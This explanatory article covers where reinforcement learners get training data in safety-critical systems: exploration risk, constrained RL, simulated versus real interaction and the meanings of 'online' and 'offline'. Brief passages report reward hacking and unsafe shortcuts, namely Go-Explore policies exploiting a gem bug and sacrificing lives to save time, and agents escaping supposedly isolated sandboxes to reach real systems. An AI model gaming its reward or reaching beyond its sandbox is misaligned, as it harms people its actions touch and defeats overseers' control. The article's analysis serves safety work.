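# Simulated or real, online or offline: how reinforcement learning gets its data in safety-critical systems

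## Reinforcement learning and why its training can do harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and seeing how well they turn out. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the method's two distinguishing features.

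Supervised learning starts from examples that come with the correct answers. A reinforcement learner gets only a score for the action it took, so it has to try other actions to find out how good they are. This is harmless in a board game, but on a real aircraft or in a real chemical plant, some of the available actions do damage.

### States, actions and rewards

One of Sutton and Barto's examples of reinforcement learning is a bioreactor, a large vat of nutrients and bacteria that makes a useful chemical. At each time step, the learner receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes temperature and other sensor readings plus the ingredients in the vat. It then picks an action, in this case a target temperature and a stirring rate. One step later, it receives the new state and a reward, perhaps the rate at which the vat is producing the chemical.

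A Markov decision process describes such a task mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything from the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if a heating element keeps giving off heat for a minute after it switches off, the state must include more than the current temperature.

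The learner usually does not have the transition probabilities. If it did, it could in principle compute good behaviour without acting on the vat. Instead it gets samples, each recording the state it was in, the action it took, and what followed.

Sutton and Barto count anything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. A robot that strips a gear while learning has therefore damaged part of its environment and slightly changed the transition probabilities it was learning about.

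### Return and the Q-function

A policy is a rule for acting. Formally, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. The aim is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, delaying a reward by 100 steps reduces its value to about 37% of the original, and a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of 100.

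Most algorithms estimate how good each action is. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return when the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. With an accurate Q for the best policy, acting well is easy: look up the values of the available actions and take the highest. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values with the following update, a sampled form of the Bellman equation that ties the value of a state to the values of its successors:

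$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Suppose the current estimate for some action is 10. The learner takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 12. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new evidence gives an estimate of $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5, the current estimate moves halfway there, to 10.9.

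Each update uses one transition: a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Modern systems replace the table of values with a neural network, but they still learn from transitions.

### Exploration

The update above changes only the estimate for the action that the learner took, so an action it never takes keeps its initial estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. The learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions with unknown results instead of those with the highest estimates. Where outcomes vary by chance, it must repeat an action many times to get a reliable estimate.

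The simplest way to explore is the ε-greedy policy. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$ the learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. Sutton and Barto ran such a learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a toy navigation task in a small grid with a crosswind. The run lasted about 8,000 steps, so roughly 800 actions were random. The learner's preferred route became optimal long before the end, but its trips still averaged about 17 steps, compared with the minimum of 15, because it kept taking random actions.

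Two wasted steps matter little, but the theory behind exploration is more worrying. Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if it keeps updating every pair of state and action, and Sutton and Barto point out that any method guaranteed to find optimal behaviour in the general case needs the same condition. Taken literally, "every pair" includes shutting the relief valve at full pressure. No engineer would allow this, and none has to, because the condition applies to a learner that starts with no knowledge of the task. Leaving out the dangerous actions therefore requires knowledge from another source.

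### On-policy and off-policy algorithms

An on-policy algorithm evaluates or improves the policy that is choosing the actions. An off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy from data produced by another, called the behaviour policy. Q-learning is off-policy. The "max" in its update gives the value of acting optimally from the next step on, even if the learner is about to pick an action at random. Sarsa, its on-policy relative, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the learner actually takes next, even if that action is random.

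Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid with a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. Both algorithms choose a move at random with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge, and keeps falling off during training. With four possible moves, a learner beside the cliff randomly steps off it with probability $0.1 \times 1/4 = 2.5\%$ at each step, so a walk of ten steps along the edge includes a fall about 22% of the time. Sarsa learns a longer route further from the edge and collects more reward during training.

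Without the random moves, however, the Q-learning route is completely safe as well as shorter. A learner can therefore cause harm during training and still end up with a harmless policy, so evidence that the finished policy is safe does not show that its training was safe.

Off-policy algorithms are attractive because they can use data generated by another policy. This behaviour policy can be a conventional controller or a human expert, provided that it at least occasionally takes every action that the policy under study would take. Sutton and Barto call this condition coverage.

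Many off-policy algorithms also reuse their own old data through a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they sample repeatedly for updates. Lin introduced the idea in 1992, and it became prominent in deep learning through a system that learned to play Atari video games. Neural networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier when they train on a stream of new experience, and replaying old transitions counteracts this. The old transitions come from earlier versions of the policy, so the algorithm must be able to learn from off-policy data. Off-policy algorithms can still collect new data, as the learner on the cliff edge did when it gathered every transition itself.

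### Costs and safety limits

In a safety-critical system, some outcomes injure people or destroy equipment. Subtracting a large penalty from the reward for such outcomes, as in the cliff example, doesn't always prevent them, because the learner will still risk them if the gain is large enough. Suppose a burst pipe carries a penalty of 1,000, and running the vat hotter adds 0.2 to the reward at each step but raises the chance of a burst by 1 in 10,000. The expected penalty is 0.1 per step, so running hot scores higher. A penalty of 10,000 would reverse the choice, but the designer can't know that without the burst probability, which is often unknown before training.

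Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore keep a separate cost signal. At each step the learner receives a reward $r_t$ and also a cost $c_t$, and it has to maximise the one while holding the other under a limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as follows for episodes of $H$ steps:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le \kappa$$

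If the cost is 1 whenever the system breaks a safety limit and 0 otherwise, the constraint caps the expected number of violations per episode. The designer can set this cap without expressing the harm of a burst pipe as an amount of chemical.

The guarantee is weaker than it may look because the cap applies to an average: $\kappa = 0.01$ allows one violation per hundred episodes, and only $\kappa = 0$ rules violations out. Another common version discounts future costs just as the return discounts future rewards. *SGPC* (2026) does this, with one Q-function for reward and a second for cost. At $\gamma = 0.99$, damage that shows up 1,000 steps after the action that caused it has a weight of about 0.00004, so slow corrosion adds almost nothing to the sum. The constraint may also be unknown. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses this case with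 a learned cost function, but an error in that function is an error about what counts as harm.

The constraint applies to the policy that the learner is searching for. The policies it runs during training can break the limit any number of times, unless the algorithm restricts those too.

### How small risks add up

If each step carries a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ steps is

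$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $n$ is 10,000, this is about 63%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes.

| Steps | Time at 10 steps a second | Risk of 1 in 10,000 per step | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 min 40 s | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 17 min | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | practically 100% | 63% |

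The steps are not independent, because a vat that is too hot now will probably be too hot a tenth of a second later. The formula still holds if $p$ is the chance of a violation at the next step given that none has happened yet. Assuming a constant $p$ is less realistic, because a learner that starts from nothing acts almost at random at first, so its early steps are likely to be riskier than its later ones.

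A run without safety violations is weak evidence that a policy is safe. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation at each step has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without one. To rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 30,000 violation-free steps from the same policy, but the policy keeps changing during learning.

All this matters more because reinforcement learning can need a lot of data. Model-free reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, builds no model of the transition probabilities. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "data hungry" and lists no intrinsic safety guarantees for it. The paper also notes that purely data-driven methods may need amounts of data that are costly or infeasible to collect on a real system. Sutton and Barto ask how a learner can get enough experience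 to perform well while keeping the probability of harm during learning acceptably low. Control engineers have long faced a version of this problem with aircraft and delicate chemical processes, and they rely on careful modelling, validation and extensive testing.

Schoellig and colleagues give three places where a model-free learner can get its data: a simulator, the system itself, or a fixed dataset. These sources differ in two separate ways. The first is whether the learner's actions during training affect a computed model or the real system. The second is whether the learner can gather new data or must use a record of steps that someone or something else has already taken.

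## What makes an interaction simulated or real

An interaction is simulated if the learner's choice of action cannot change the target system (the one the policy is for) or anything else of value. Otherwise, it is real. For example, trying an extreme stirring rate on the actual bioreactor can break the stirrer, while trying it on a computed model can at worst produce a bad number in the computer's memory.

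The words "choice of action" are there because every simulation uses some resources. A computer simulating a vat uses electricity and wears out, but exploring different stirring rates doesn't make it use much more electricity or wear out much faster.

Whether an interaction is simulated or real doesn't depend on how realistic it is. Training in a simulator is harmless while it lasts, whether the simulator is crude or excellent. A real interaction also need not be dangerous. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow* (Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth, 2026), a learner opens and closes three air valves in a wind tunnel, where a bad sequence of commands does little more than disturb the airflow over a ramp.

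Training on data from the real system has no standard name. "Experiment-based learning" describes it well, but a search for that term will miss most of the literature. Researchers more often write "real-world RL" (reinforcement learning), "learning on hardware" or "training directly in physical experiments". The phrase "real time" in a title doesn't show whether the data came from a real system, because it describes how quickly a controller must respond, and some simulators run in real time too. Many papers simply write "environment". According to *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), that word can mean a numerical solver, a faster simplified model or a physical experiment in work on controlling fluid flows.

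### What simulators usually add

Simulators can usually be reset to an earlier state, run quickly and in many parallel copies, and give access to information that the finished policy won't have. Real systems can also have all of these features, and simulators can lack them, so none of them defines a simulator, though people often treat one as if it did.

Neither easy resets nor parallel copies make an interaction simulated. A laboratory can put a robot arm back in its starting position after every trial, though never in exactly the same condition, while some simulators are hard to reset because they contain hidden variables that affect what happens next. A laboratory can also run ten robot arms at once, and each of them can still break.

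Hidden information is also available in a well-equipped laboratory. *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to move two flaps at the back of a model vehicle in a wind tunnel, using readings from 64 pressure sensors on the vehicle. The tunnel also had two instruments that a car on the road lacks: a force balance under the floor, which measured the drag needed to compute the reward, and a camera in the ceiling, which recorded the airflow.

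### Is simulation faster?

Speed is the advantage people are most likely to take for granted. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments*, tested the same learning algorithm in a water tank and in a simulator. In the tank, they towed a cylinder about 5 cm thick with two much thinner cylinders just behind it. The algorithm set the thinner cylinders' spin ten times a second, based on the drag and the sideways force.

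Each towing run lasted 40 seconds. The carriage then returned to its starting point, the algorithm updated the policy from all the runs so far, and the team waited two minutes so that one run wouldn't disturb the next. After about ten runs, or half an hour, the algorithm had learned to spin the thin cylinders at nearly full speed in opposite directions, which lowers the drag coefficient to about 0.72, compared with 1.17 when they stand still. Drag had also been lowest at these settings in a separate series of 169 runs at constant speeds.

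The simulated flow was two-dimensional and had a Reynolds number of 500, compared with 10,160 in the tank. The Reynolds number measures a fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity. At higher values, the flow contains finer eddies, which take more computation to simulate. Even this much easier simulation took 10 minutes per episode on a single processor core, about three times as long as a real run including its pause. Learning stabilized after only four episodes, so the simulated training took about 40 minutes, slightly longer than the real training.

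The journal version later that year, *Reinforcement learning for bluff body active flow control in experiments and simulations*, includes a three-dimensional simulation at the same Reynolds number as the tank. Each episode now took 1.1 hours on 64 cores, even after the team shortened episodes from 360 actions to 10. The full 500 episodes took more than three weeks and produced much the same policy as training in the tank. One cycle of the swirling wake took about four and a half hours to compute, compared with 7 or 8 seconds in the laboratory, including pauses.

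The simulation also gave the pressure and velocity everywhere around the cylinders, which helped the team explain why the drag fell. Learning in simulation worked without the noise filter needed in the tank, where a learner without the filter still hadn't matched the best result after 200 runs. Fan and colleagues say that running several simulations in parallel could have shortened the three weeks.

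How rewards were defined and counted also made a large difference. When the team left the sideways force out of the reward, the learner in the tank needed about 155 runs instead of 10. In Avdiiv and colleagues' wind tunnel, a learner that credited each valve command with only the next four rewards, covering about the time the flow takes to respond, settled within about 20 episodes of 6 seconds. One that added up all the rewards to the end of the episode was still changing its behaviour after 500 episodes.

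Both 2020 results come from one cylinder in one tank, but later experiments also show that learning on a real flow can be quick. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in 300 episodes of 40 seconds each, and it cut the drag on the model vehicle by 3.64%, compared with 2% for the best conventional controller they cite. They trained in the tunnel because policies from simulators transfer poorly to highly turbulent flows. Other researchers simplify the simulation so that it needs less computation. Font, Alcántara-Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning for active flow control in a turbulent separation bubble*, trained a policy on a coarse computing grid and found that it still worked on a fine one, as long as the coarse grid captured the main features of the flow. On the fine grid, the policy shrank a region of separated flow by 9.0%, compared with 6.8% for periodic forcing.

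Simulating a simpler machine can be much faster than running it. In *Learning to Control DC Motor for Micromobility in Real Time*, Poudel, Watson and Li (2021) trained a policy to control an electric motor that turns a golf cart's steering wheel. Their simulator ran 300 episodes in under two minutes, while 150 episodes on the motor took more than ten minutes.

| Study | Training took place in | One episode | Episodes | Total |
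|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 2D simulation, Reynolds number 500 | 10 min | 4 | 40 min |
| Fan and colleagues | Water tank, Reynolds number 10,160 | 3–4 min | about 10 | about 30 min |
| Fan and colleagues | 3D simulation, Reynolds number 10,160 | 1.1 h | 500 | over 3 weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wind tunnel | 40 s | 300 | 3 h 20 min of flow |
| Avdiiv and colleagues | Wind tunnel | 6 s | about 20 | 2 min of flow |
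| Poudel and colleagues | Motor simulator | 0.4 s | 300 | 1 min 53 s |
| Poudel and colleagues | Real motor | 4 s | 150 | 10 min 35 s |

Avdiiv and colleagues advise caution in comparing training times across set-ups, and these tasks differ in difficulty, hardware and stopping point. The two wind-tunnel totals also exclude the time between episodes. Still, the table is enough to rule out defining simulated and real interactions by their speed. A simulator has to compute what the real system does by itself, which takes little computation for a motor and a great deal for turbulent water.

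### Digital twins and rehearsal simulators

Nan Jiang, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Illinois, once suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks. A collaborator objected that modelling how radio beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The two meant different things by "simulator", and *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Jiang, 2025) describes both.

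The collaborator was thinking of a digital twin, a simulator so accurate that a policy trained in it can be used on the real system. (Engineers also use the term for a model they keep updating with sensor data from a particular machine.) Jiang wanted what he calls a "vibe simulator", or more plainly a "rehearsal simulator". This is a cheap, rough model for testing the whole procedure: how to collect data, which algorithm to run on it and how to evaluate the result. The team discards the policies trained in the simulator and repeats the procedure on the real system.

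A team using a digital twin can ignore the real system's restrictions and run millions of trials that no plant manager would permit. A rehearsal simulator is useful only if the team copies those restrictions. For example, if a hospital will supply only past records, the team has to generate a fixed set of simulated records and train on that, because they would learn nothing about their actual project from a procedure that relies on fresh trials.

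Poudel and colleagues used their motor simulator largely to compare network sizes, exploration schedules and other settings, then used some of the best ones on the hardware. The policy that turned the real steering wheel was trained on the real motor.

The difference matters for safety because all the exploration can take place in a digital twin, while a policy rehearsed in a simulator still needs data that someone or something must produce by acting on the real system. Rehearsal can catch programming errors and hopeless ideas beforehand, but Jiang says it offers no guarantee beyond that. A statement such as "we tested the method in simulation first" could describe either arrangement, so readers can't tell from it whether the learner explored on real equipment.

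### The Go-Explore dispute

The same confusion led to a well-known argument about an Atari game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must perform hundreds of precise actions in sequence between rewards, so a learner that explores at random almost never finds out what works. In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (November 2018), Lehman, Clune and Stanley announced a method that far outscored all earlier ones. The best previous algorithm had averaged 11,347 points. In *Go-Explore* (2019), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues report an average of 43,763 without any knowledge specific to the game.

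Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It groups similar screens by shrinking each to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels. It picks a promising situation from the archive, returns to it, takes random actions for 100 frames, and adds anything new to the archive. Once it has found high-scoring sequences of actions, a second phase trains a neural network to match their scores when the game includes some randomness.

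Go-Explore returned to earlier situations by loading a saved state of the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console, instead of playing its way back. This reduced the number of game steps it had to simulate by at least a factor of ten. Critics called loading saved states cheating, because most of the competing algorithms had to cope with randomness throughout training.

Ecoffet and colleagues reply that there are two kinds of problem. In the first, the finished policy must cope with randomness, but the training need not include any. They expect most applications to be of this kind, because engineers will usually train in a simulator first, both for safety and to get enough data. In that case, they see no principled reason to avoid using the simulator's resets. In the second, no adequate simulator exists, so the learner has to deal with randomness from the start. They limit their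 claims to the first kind.

Jiang's distinction explains why the two sides misunderstood each other. Loading a saved state is legitimate if the game stands in for a digital twin, but not if it stands in for a real system on which the learner will have to train, because nobody can restore a chemical plant to its state of ten minutes ago. Jiang complains that researchers rarely say which they mean. That seems right, and the distinction largely resolves the dispute, although ranking Go-Explore in the same table as algorithms that never used resets is still an unfair comparison.

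The 2019 paper also suggested avoiding resets by training a policy to find its own way back to a chosen situation. *First return, then explore* (2020) includes a version that does this. Its policy learned to sacrifice lives on purpose to get past hazards or back to the entrance of a room more quickly, because losing a life carried no penalty. This is only a nuisance in an emulator, but a robot with the same habit would wreck itself to save time.

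### Hard cases

Training a policy on an Atari emulator is simulated interaction under the consequence test, even though the learner acts on the same game it will later play. It trains on a private copy, where losing a thousand games changes nothing that anyone cares about. If the copy is exact, there is no simulation-to-reality gap, and even the bugs are part of the target. Ecoffet and colleagues found that in 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the best sequence exploited a bug that makes valuable gems keep appearing. They excluded those sequences to avoid inflated scores, although the trick earns real points in the game. Training on a public server would be real interaction, because the learner could spoil other people's games.

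"Hardware in the loop" usually refers to a test in which some components are physical and a computer simulates the rest. A real brake controller might receive signals from a simulated car. Crashing the simulated car damages nothing, but a command that overheats the controller does real damage, so the engineer has to decide for each component whether the interaction is simulated or real. Some researchers use the phrase more loosely. Zhang and colleagues apply it to their wind-tunnel system, in which the vehicle, the flaps and the air were all physical.

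Interaction with an engine on a test bench is real, even without a vehicle. The stakes are lower because there is no driver to hurt, but a bad command can still destroy the engine or injure a technician. The tank experiment also had a physical limit. When the surface of a thin cylinder moved more than 3.8 times as fast as the carriage, the cylinder began to shake from side to side, so Fan and colleagues capped the ratio at 3.66. Their early two-dimensional simulation had allowed a ratio of 5 because the simulated cylinder could not shake.

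Real data from a test rig can also misrepresent the target system. The vehicle in the London wind tunnel was a box 60 cm long, and a policy that works on it may fail on a full-size car. Physical rigs do include things that simulators often leave out, such as noise, delays and actuator limits (*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, 2026).

A policy can also receive live data without acting. It might read every sensor in a power station and compute what it would do, while human operators stay in control. Its data come from the real system, but its proposed actions change nothing. This counts as experiment-based learning in which the operators do all the acting. The operators can still cause accidents, but the learner doesn't add to the risk until they see its proposals and start to follow them.

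The reverse happens when engineers build a simulator from recorded data. Poudel and colleagues built their motor simulator from measurements on the real steering system, partly to protect the hardware from the jerks of a half-trained policy. Each episode starts from a random position that may have no exact match in the data, so the model has to predict what would happen rather than replay the record. The interactions are therefore simulated, even though the model came from real data. Failures in the simulator can also differ from those on the hardware. In a test with the same 100 starting positions, 21 attempts on the hardware failed because the wheel turned too fast, while 21 in the simulator stalled at the start. Collecting the measurements did involve acting on a real motor, so that part of the project needed the usual precautions.

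The last case is a software sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A learner that writes code or uses websites might train in one with imitation files, accounts and web pages. These interactions are simulated if the sandbox is sealed, however authentic its contents look. But if the sandbox has a working network connection, an action may reach somebody's actual computer, and that interaction is real even if everyone involved believes it is simulated. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in supposedly isolated test environments had reached real systems.

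Isolation is therefore a factual claim about a particular set-up, and an engineer can't check it from the learner's code alone. In the cylinder study, the learning program exchanged states and actions with the tank and the simulator through the same protocol, so only the equipment at the other end determined whether a command moved water or changed numbers. The engineer has to trace where the learner's outputs can go, including any person or program that acts on them, and do so again whenever the configuration changes. Mistaking a real set-up for a simulated one can be worse than knowingly experimenting on real equipment, because people let a learner in a simulator act at random, without limits or supervision, which they would never permit on equipment they knew to be real.

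## What online and offline mean

A simulator or a real machine can supply fresh data throughout training, but a fixed record can't. Researchers usually call training with fresh data "online" and training on a fixed record "offline". But each word has at least four meanings in the literature, and the same training run can be online in one sense and offline in another.

### Four meanings

In reinforcement learning, "online" and "offline" most often describe how data is collected. In online training, the learner's own current or recent policies collect new data as training proceeds. In offline training, the learner has only a fixed dataset collected beforehand, so its choices affect nothing until someone runs the finished policy.

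"Online" can also describe when an algorithm updates. An online algorithm in this sense changes its parameters after each observation, while an offline algorithm learns from many saved observations together. Sutton and Barto, for instance, call a method off-line if it makes all its updates at the end of an episode.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a general recipe for Q-learning that shows how these two senses differ. In each round, the learner takes $S$ steps in its environment, adds them to a store of data, and then makes $U$ updates to its Q-function. The original Q-learning algorithm has $S = 1$ and $U = 1$, so it is online in both senses. With $S = 1{,}000$ and $U = 1{,}000$, the learner still collects its own data but updates in batches. If $S = 0$ and somebody filled the store beforehand, the learner is offline in the data-collection sense,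 however many updates it makes.

Control engineers often use the words differently. To them, online learning changes a model or controller while the system is doing its job, and offline learning takes place separately, usually beforehand. A robot arm that practises in a laboratory for a month before its release is learning offline in this sense, even if it chooses every movement itself and damages itself in the process.

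In learning theory, online learning means that data arrive in sequence, the learner has to act or predict at each point, and its mistakes along the way count. The usual measure is regret, the total reward the learner gives up compared with the best policy. Over $T$ episodes, it is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \,\right]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $\pi_t$ is the policy the learner runs in episode $t$. If the best policy earns 100 per episode and the learner's first three policies earn 60, 80 and 90, its regret is 40 + 20 + 10 = 70. An offline learner in this sense has all its data in advance, and only its final answer counts.

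Theorists usually look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the regret after $T$ episodes is $10\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per episode is 1 after 100 episodes and 0.1 after 10,000. This average covers all the policies used so far, so it doesn't identify a good one to keep. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that low regret therefore doesn't directly give a near-optimal policy, although a further conversion step can produce one.

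### From "batch" to "offline"

Before reinforcement learning on fixed datasets was called "offline", researchers called it "batch reinforcement learning", a term already in use in 2005. But "batch" was ambiguous, because many algorithms take in one batch of data, update the policy and then go back for another. In their 2012 survey *Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller therefore distinguished pure batch learning, in which the dataset never changes, from growing batch learning, in which the learner sometimes collects more data.

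Levine and colleagues used "offline" for the pure version because they wanted a word that didn't need this qualification. In their definition, the learner receives a static set of transitions and must find the best policy it can without interacting with the environment. It may not know which behaviour policy produced the data. They give "fully off-policy" as another name for this setting.

Replacing "batch" with "offline" removed one ambiguity but introduced others, because "offline" already had other meanings in control engineering and learning theory.

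### The same word in recent papers

Robotics researchers sometimes use "offline" for any training away from the real robot. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) write in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* that learning in most existing robotic systems takes place "entirely offline, within a simulator or using a fixed dataset of demonstrations". But a learner in a simulator chooses its own actions and continuously collects fresh data, so it is online in the data-collection sense. Their usage usefully separates real experience from everything else, but it groups learners that can try millions of actions in a simulator with learners that only use a fixed dataset and try none.

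Schoellig and colleagues use two of the meanings in one tutorial. Early on, they say that they focus on offline learning, in which data collection and learning are typically separate from the controller's operation. When they discuss reinforcement learning, they call a learner "online" if it can actively query its environment, whether that is a simulator or a physical system, and "offline" if it has a fixed dataset. A policy that learns by trial and error in a simulator before its release is therefore offline by the early definition and online by the later one. The definitions differ because the tutorial brings together two fields, each with its own normal usage.

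Data that control engineers call "offline" can still come from exploration. In one of the tutorial's worked examples, a controller has to reach a goal on flat ground using at least 51 recorded data points of inputs and position measurements. The "offline data" come from feeding random inputs to the system. On real equipment, this would be an experiment with random actions, although it would end before the controller went into operation. The tutorial also uses "online" for a planner that looks ahead before choosing each action, which need not involve any learning.

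*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) uses "online" for exploration in the actual environment and "offline" for training in a small simulation. The learner starts online. If it breaks a safety requirement too often, a program builds a simplified model from the states and actions seen so far, then extracts a small part of the model in which the learner is likely to break the requirement again. The learner trains in a simulation of that part, receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state, and then returns to the actual environment. In preliminary experiments, the method reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard Q-learning algorithms.

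Everything in the small simulation comes from the learner's own records, so this phase adds no new information about the environment. In the data-collection sense, the phase is offline if the simulation is considered part of the learner, and online if it is considered an environment that the learner queries. The method as a whole is online either way, because the learner keeps going back for new data. In the experiments, the "actual environment" was also a program, since the test problems came from earlier papers and from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, so "online" did not mean "on a real machine".

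### Offline and off-policy

"Offline" is also easy to confuse with "off-policy". An algorithm is off-policy if it can learn from another policy's data. Engineers can use such an algorithm offline, with no new data coming in, or online, with new data arriving during training.

An off-policy learner can collect all its own data, as Q-learning does on the cliff edge. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a popular off-policy algorithm for controlling robots. In its standard form, it takes one step, stores the result, updates its policy from a sample of the stored data, and takes the next step with the new policy. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* that SAC runs between half a million and a million different policies while learning a standard benchmark task. They class both on-policy and off-policy algorithms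 of this kind as online.

Some common ways of presenting the field encourage the confusion. Levine and colleagues illustrate online, off-policy and offline learning in three separate diagrams, although the off-policy learner also collects data. The blog post *A Practical Way to Classify RL* places on-policy, off-policy and offline learning on a single scale according to where the data come from. This has a good mathematical basis, because off-policy and offline methods both learn from data collected by a policy other than the one the algorithm is improving, and they can use the same equations. But those equations don't show whether the learner is still collecting data.

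Any off-policy algorithm can in principle run offline if we fill its store with old data and set $S = 0$. Many of them then learn poor policies because they can no longer test their estimates by acting.

On-policy algorithms are a worse fit for a fixed dataset because, after the first update, the data no longer come from the current policy. One-step methods stop after that update. They estimate the value of the behaviour policy from its own data and improve on it once. *A Practical Way to Classify RL* describes this as a natural choice when interaction is severely limited, but one that can be too conservative.

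For safety, the practical point is that "we used an off-policy algorithm" doesn't tell anyone whether the learner explored.

### Four cases

The table below applies the four meanings to four projects. The first uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm that collects a batch of data with its current policy, learns from it and then discards it. In the second, a laboratory robot updates its policy only after each episode ends, as the robots of As and colleagues did. In the third, a company collects driving data from its vehicles and retrains their policy once a month. The fourth uses a hospital's treatment records, in which physicians chose all the actions.

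| Case | Data collection | Timing of updates | Operation | Learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in a simulator, with the robot switched off | Online | Offline: updates follow each batch | Offline: training ends before release | Offline if only the final policy counts |
| Laboratory robot updated between episodes | Online | Offline: updates follow each episode | Offline: the robot is not yet in service | Online if losses during training count |
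| Vehicle fleet retrained monthly | Online if the learner's policy drives | Offline: updates follow each month | Online: the policy changes after release | Online if losses on the road count |
| Fixed hospital record | Offline | Usually offline: the whole record is available at once | Offline | Offline: the learner takes no actions that could add regret |

An engineer on any of these projects could truthfully say that the training was offline. Only the hospital project is offline in every sense.

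The fleet is the hardest to classify. If the company's software does the driving, the training is online, because each new policy learns from data that earlier policies collected. If humans drive while the software only records, each monthly run is offline training on a larger dataset. Many fleets would mix the two. The fleet's entry in the operation column is also debatable, because the policy changes over the fleet's working life but not during any one drive.

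Entries in the learning-theory column depend on how people judge the result. PPO in a simulator also accumulates regret, but a team that will discard all the early policies has little reason to measure it.

From here on, "online" and "offline" refer to data collection unless stated otherwise. "In-service learning" means changing the policy while the released system is in operation.

The data-collection sense suits questions about harm during training because a learner can cause harm only if someone or something carries out its choices. In offline training, nobody does, so the learner that only watches a power station causes no harm, and one that reads hospital records adds none to any the physicians caused. In online training, the learner's partly trained policies choose the actions, which have real consequences if the system is real.

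The other senses of "online" and "offline" are less useful distinctions here. A robot that updates only at the end of an episode can hit a person just as hard as one that updates after every step, and either could do so in a laboratory before its release. Release does change who is exposed to the risk and who supervises the robot, so in-service learning needs its own term.

Regret counts the reward lost while the learner is still learning, so it seems more promising, but the total doesn't show whether the losses were spread out or came from one disaster. A learner that loses 1,000 points in one episode has the same regret as one that loses a tenth of a point in each of 10,000 episodes. Regret also reflects harm only to the extent that the designer has included that harm in the reward.

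### Growing batches and deployment efficiency

Many real projects fall between constant data collection and a fixed record. In growing-batch learning, engineers freeze the policy, let it collect a large batch, retrain it on all the data so far, and run the new version to collect the next batch. The training is online because the learner's own policies collect the data, but each round of retraining works like offline learning. The monthly fleet follows this pattern if its software does the driving. *A Practical Way to Classify RL* describes a similar cycle for large robot models such as Generalist's GEN-0, which adds new data to a shared collection between rounds of retraining. It also recommends making a small improvement in each cycle and checking its safety before going further.

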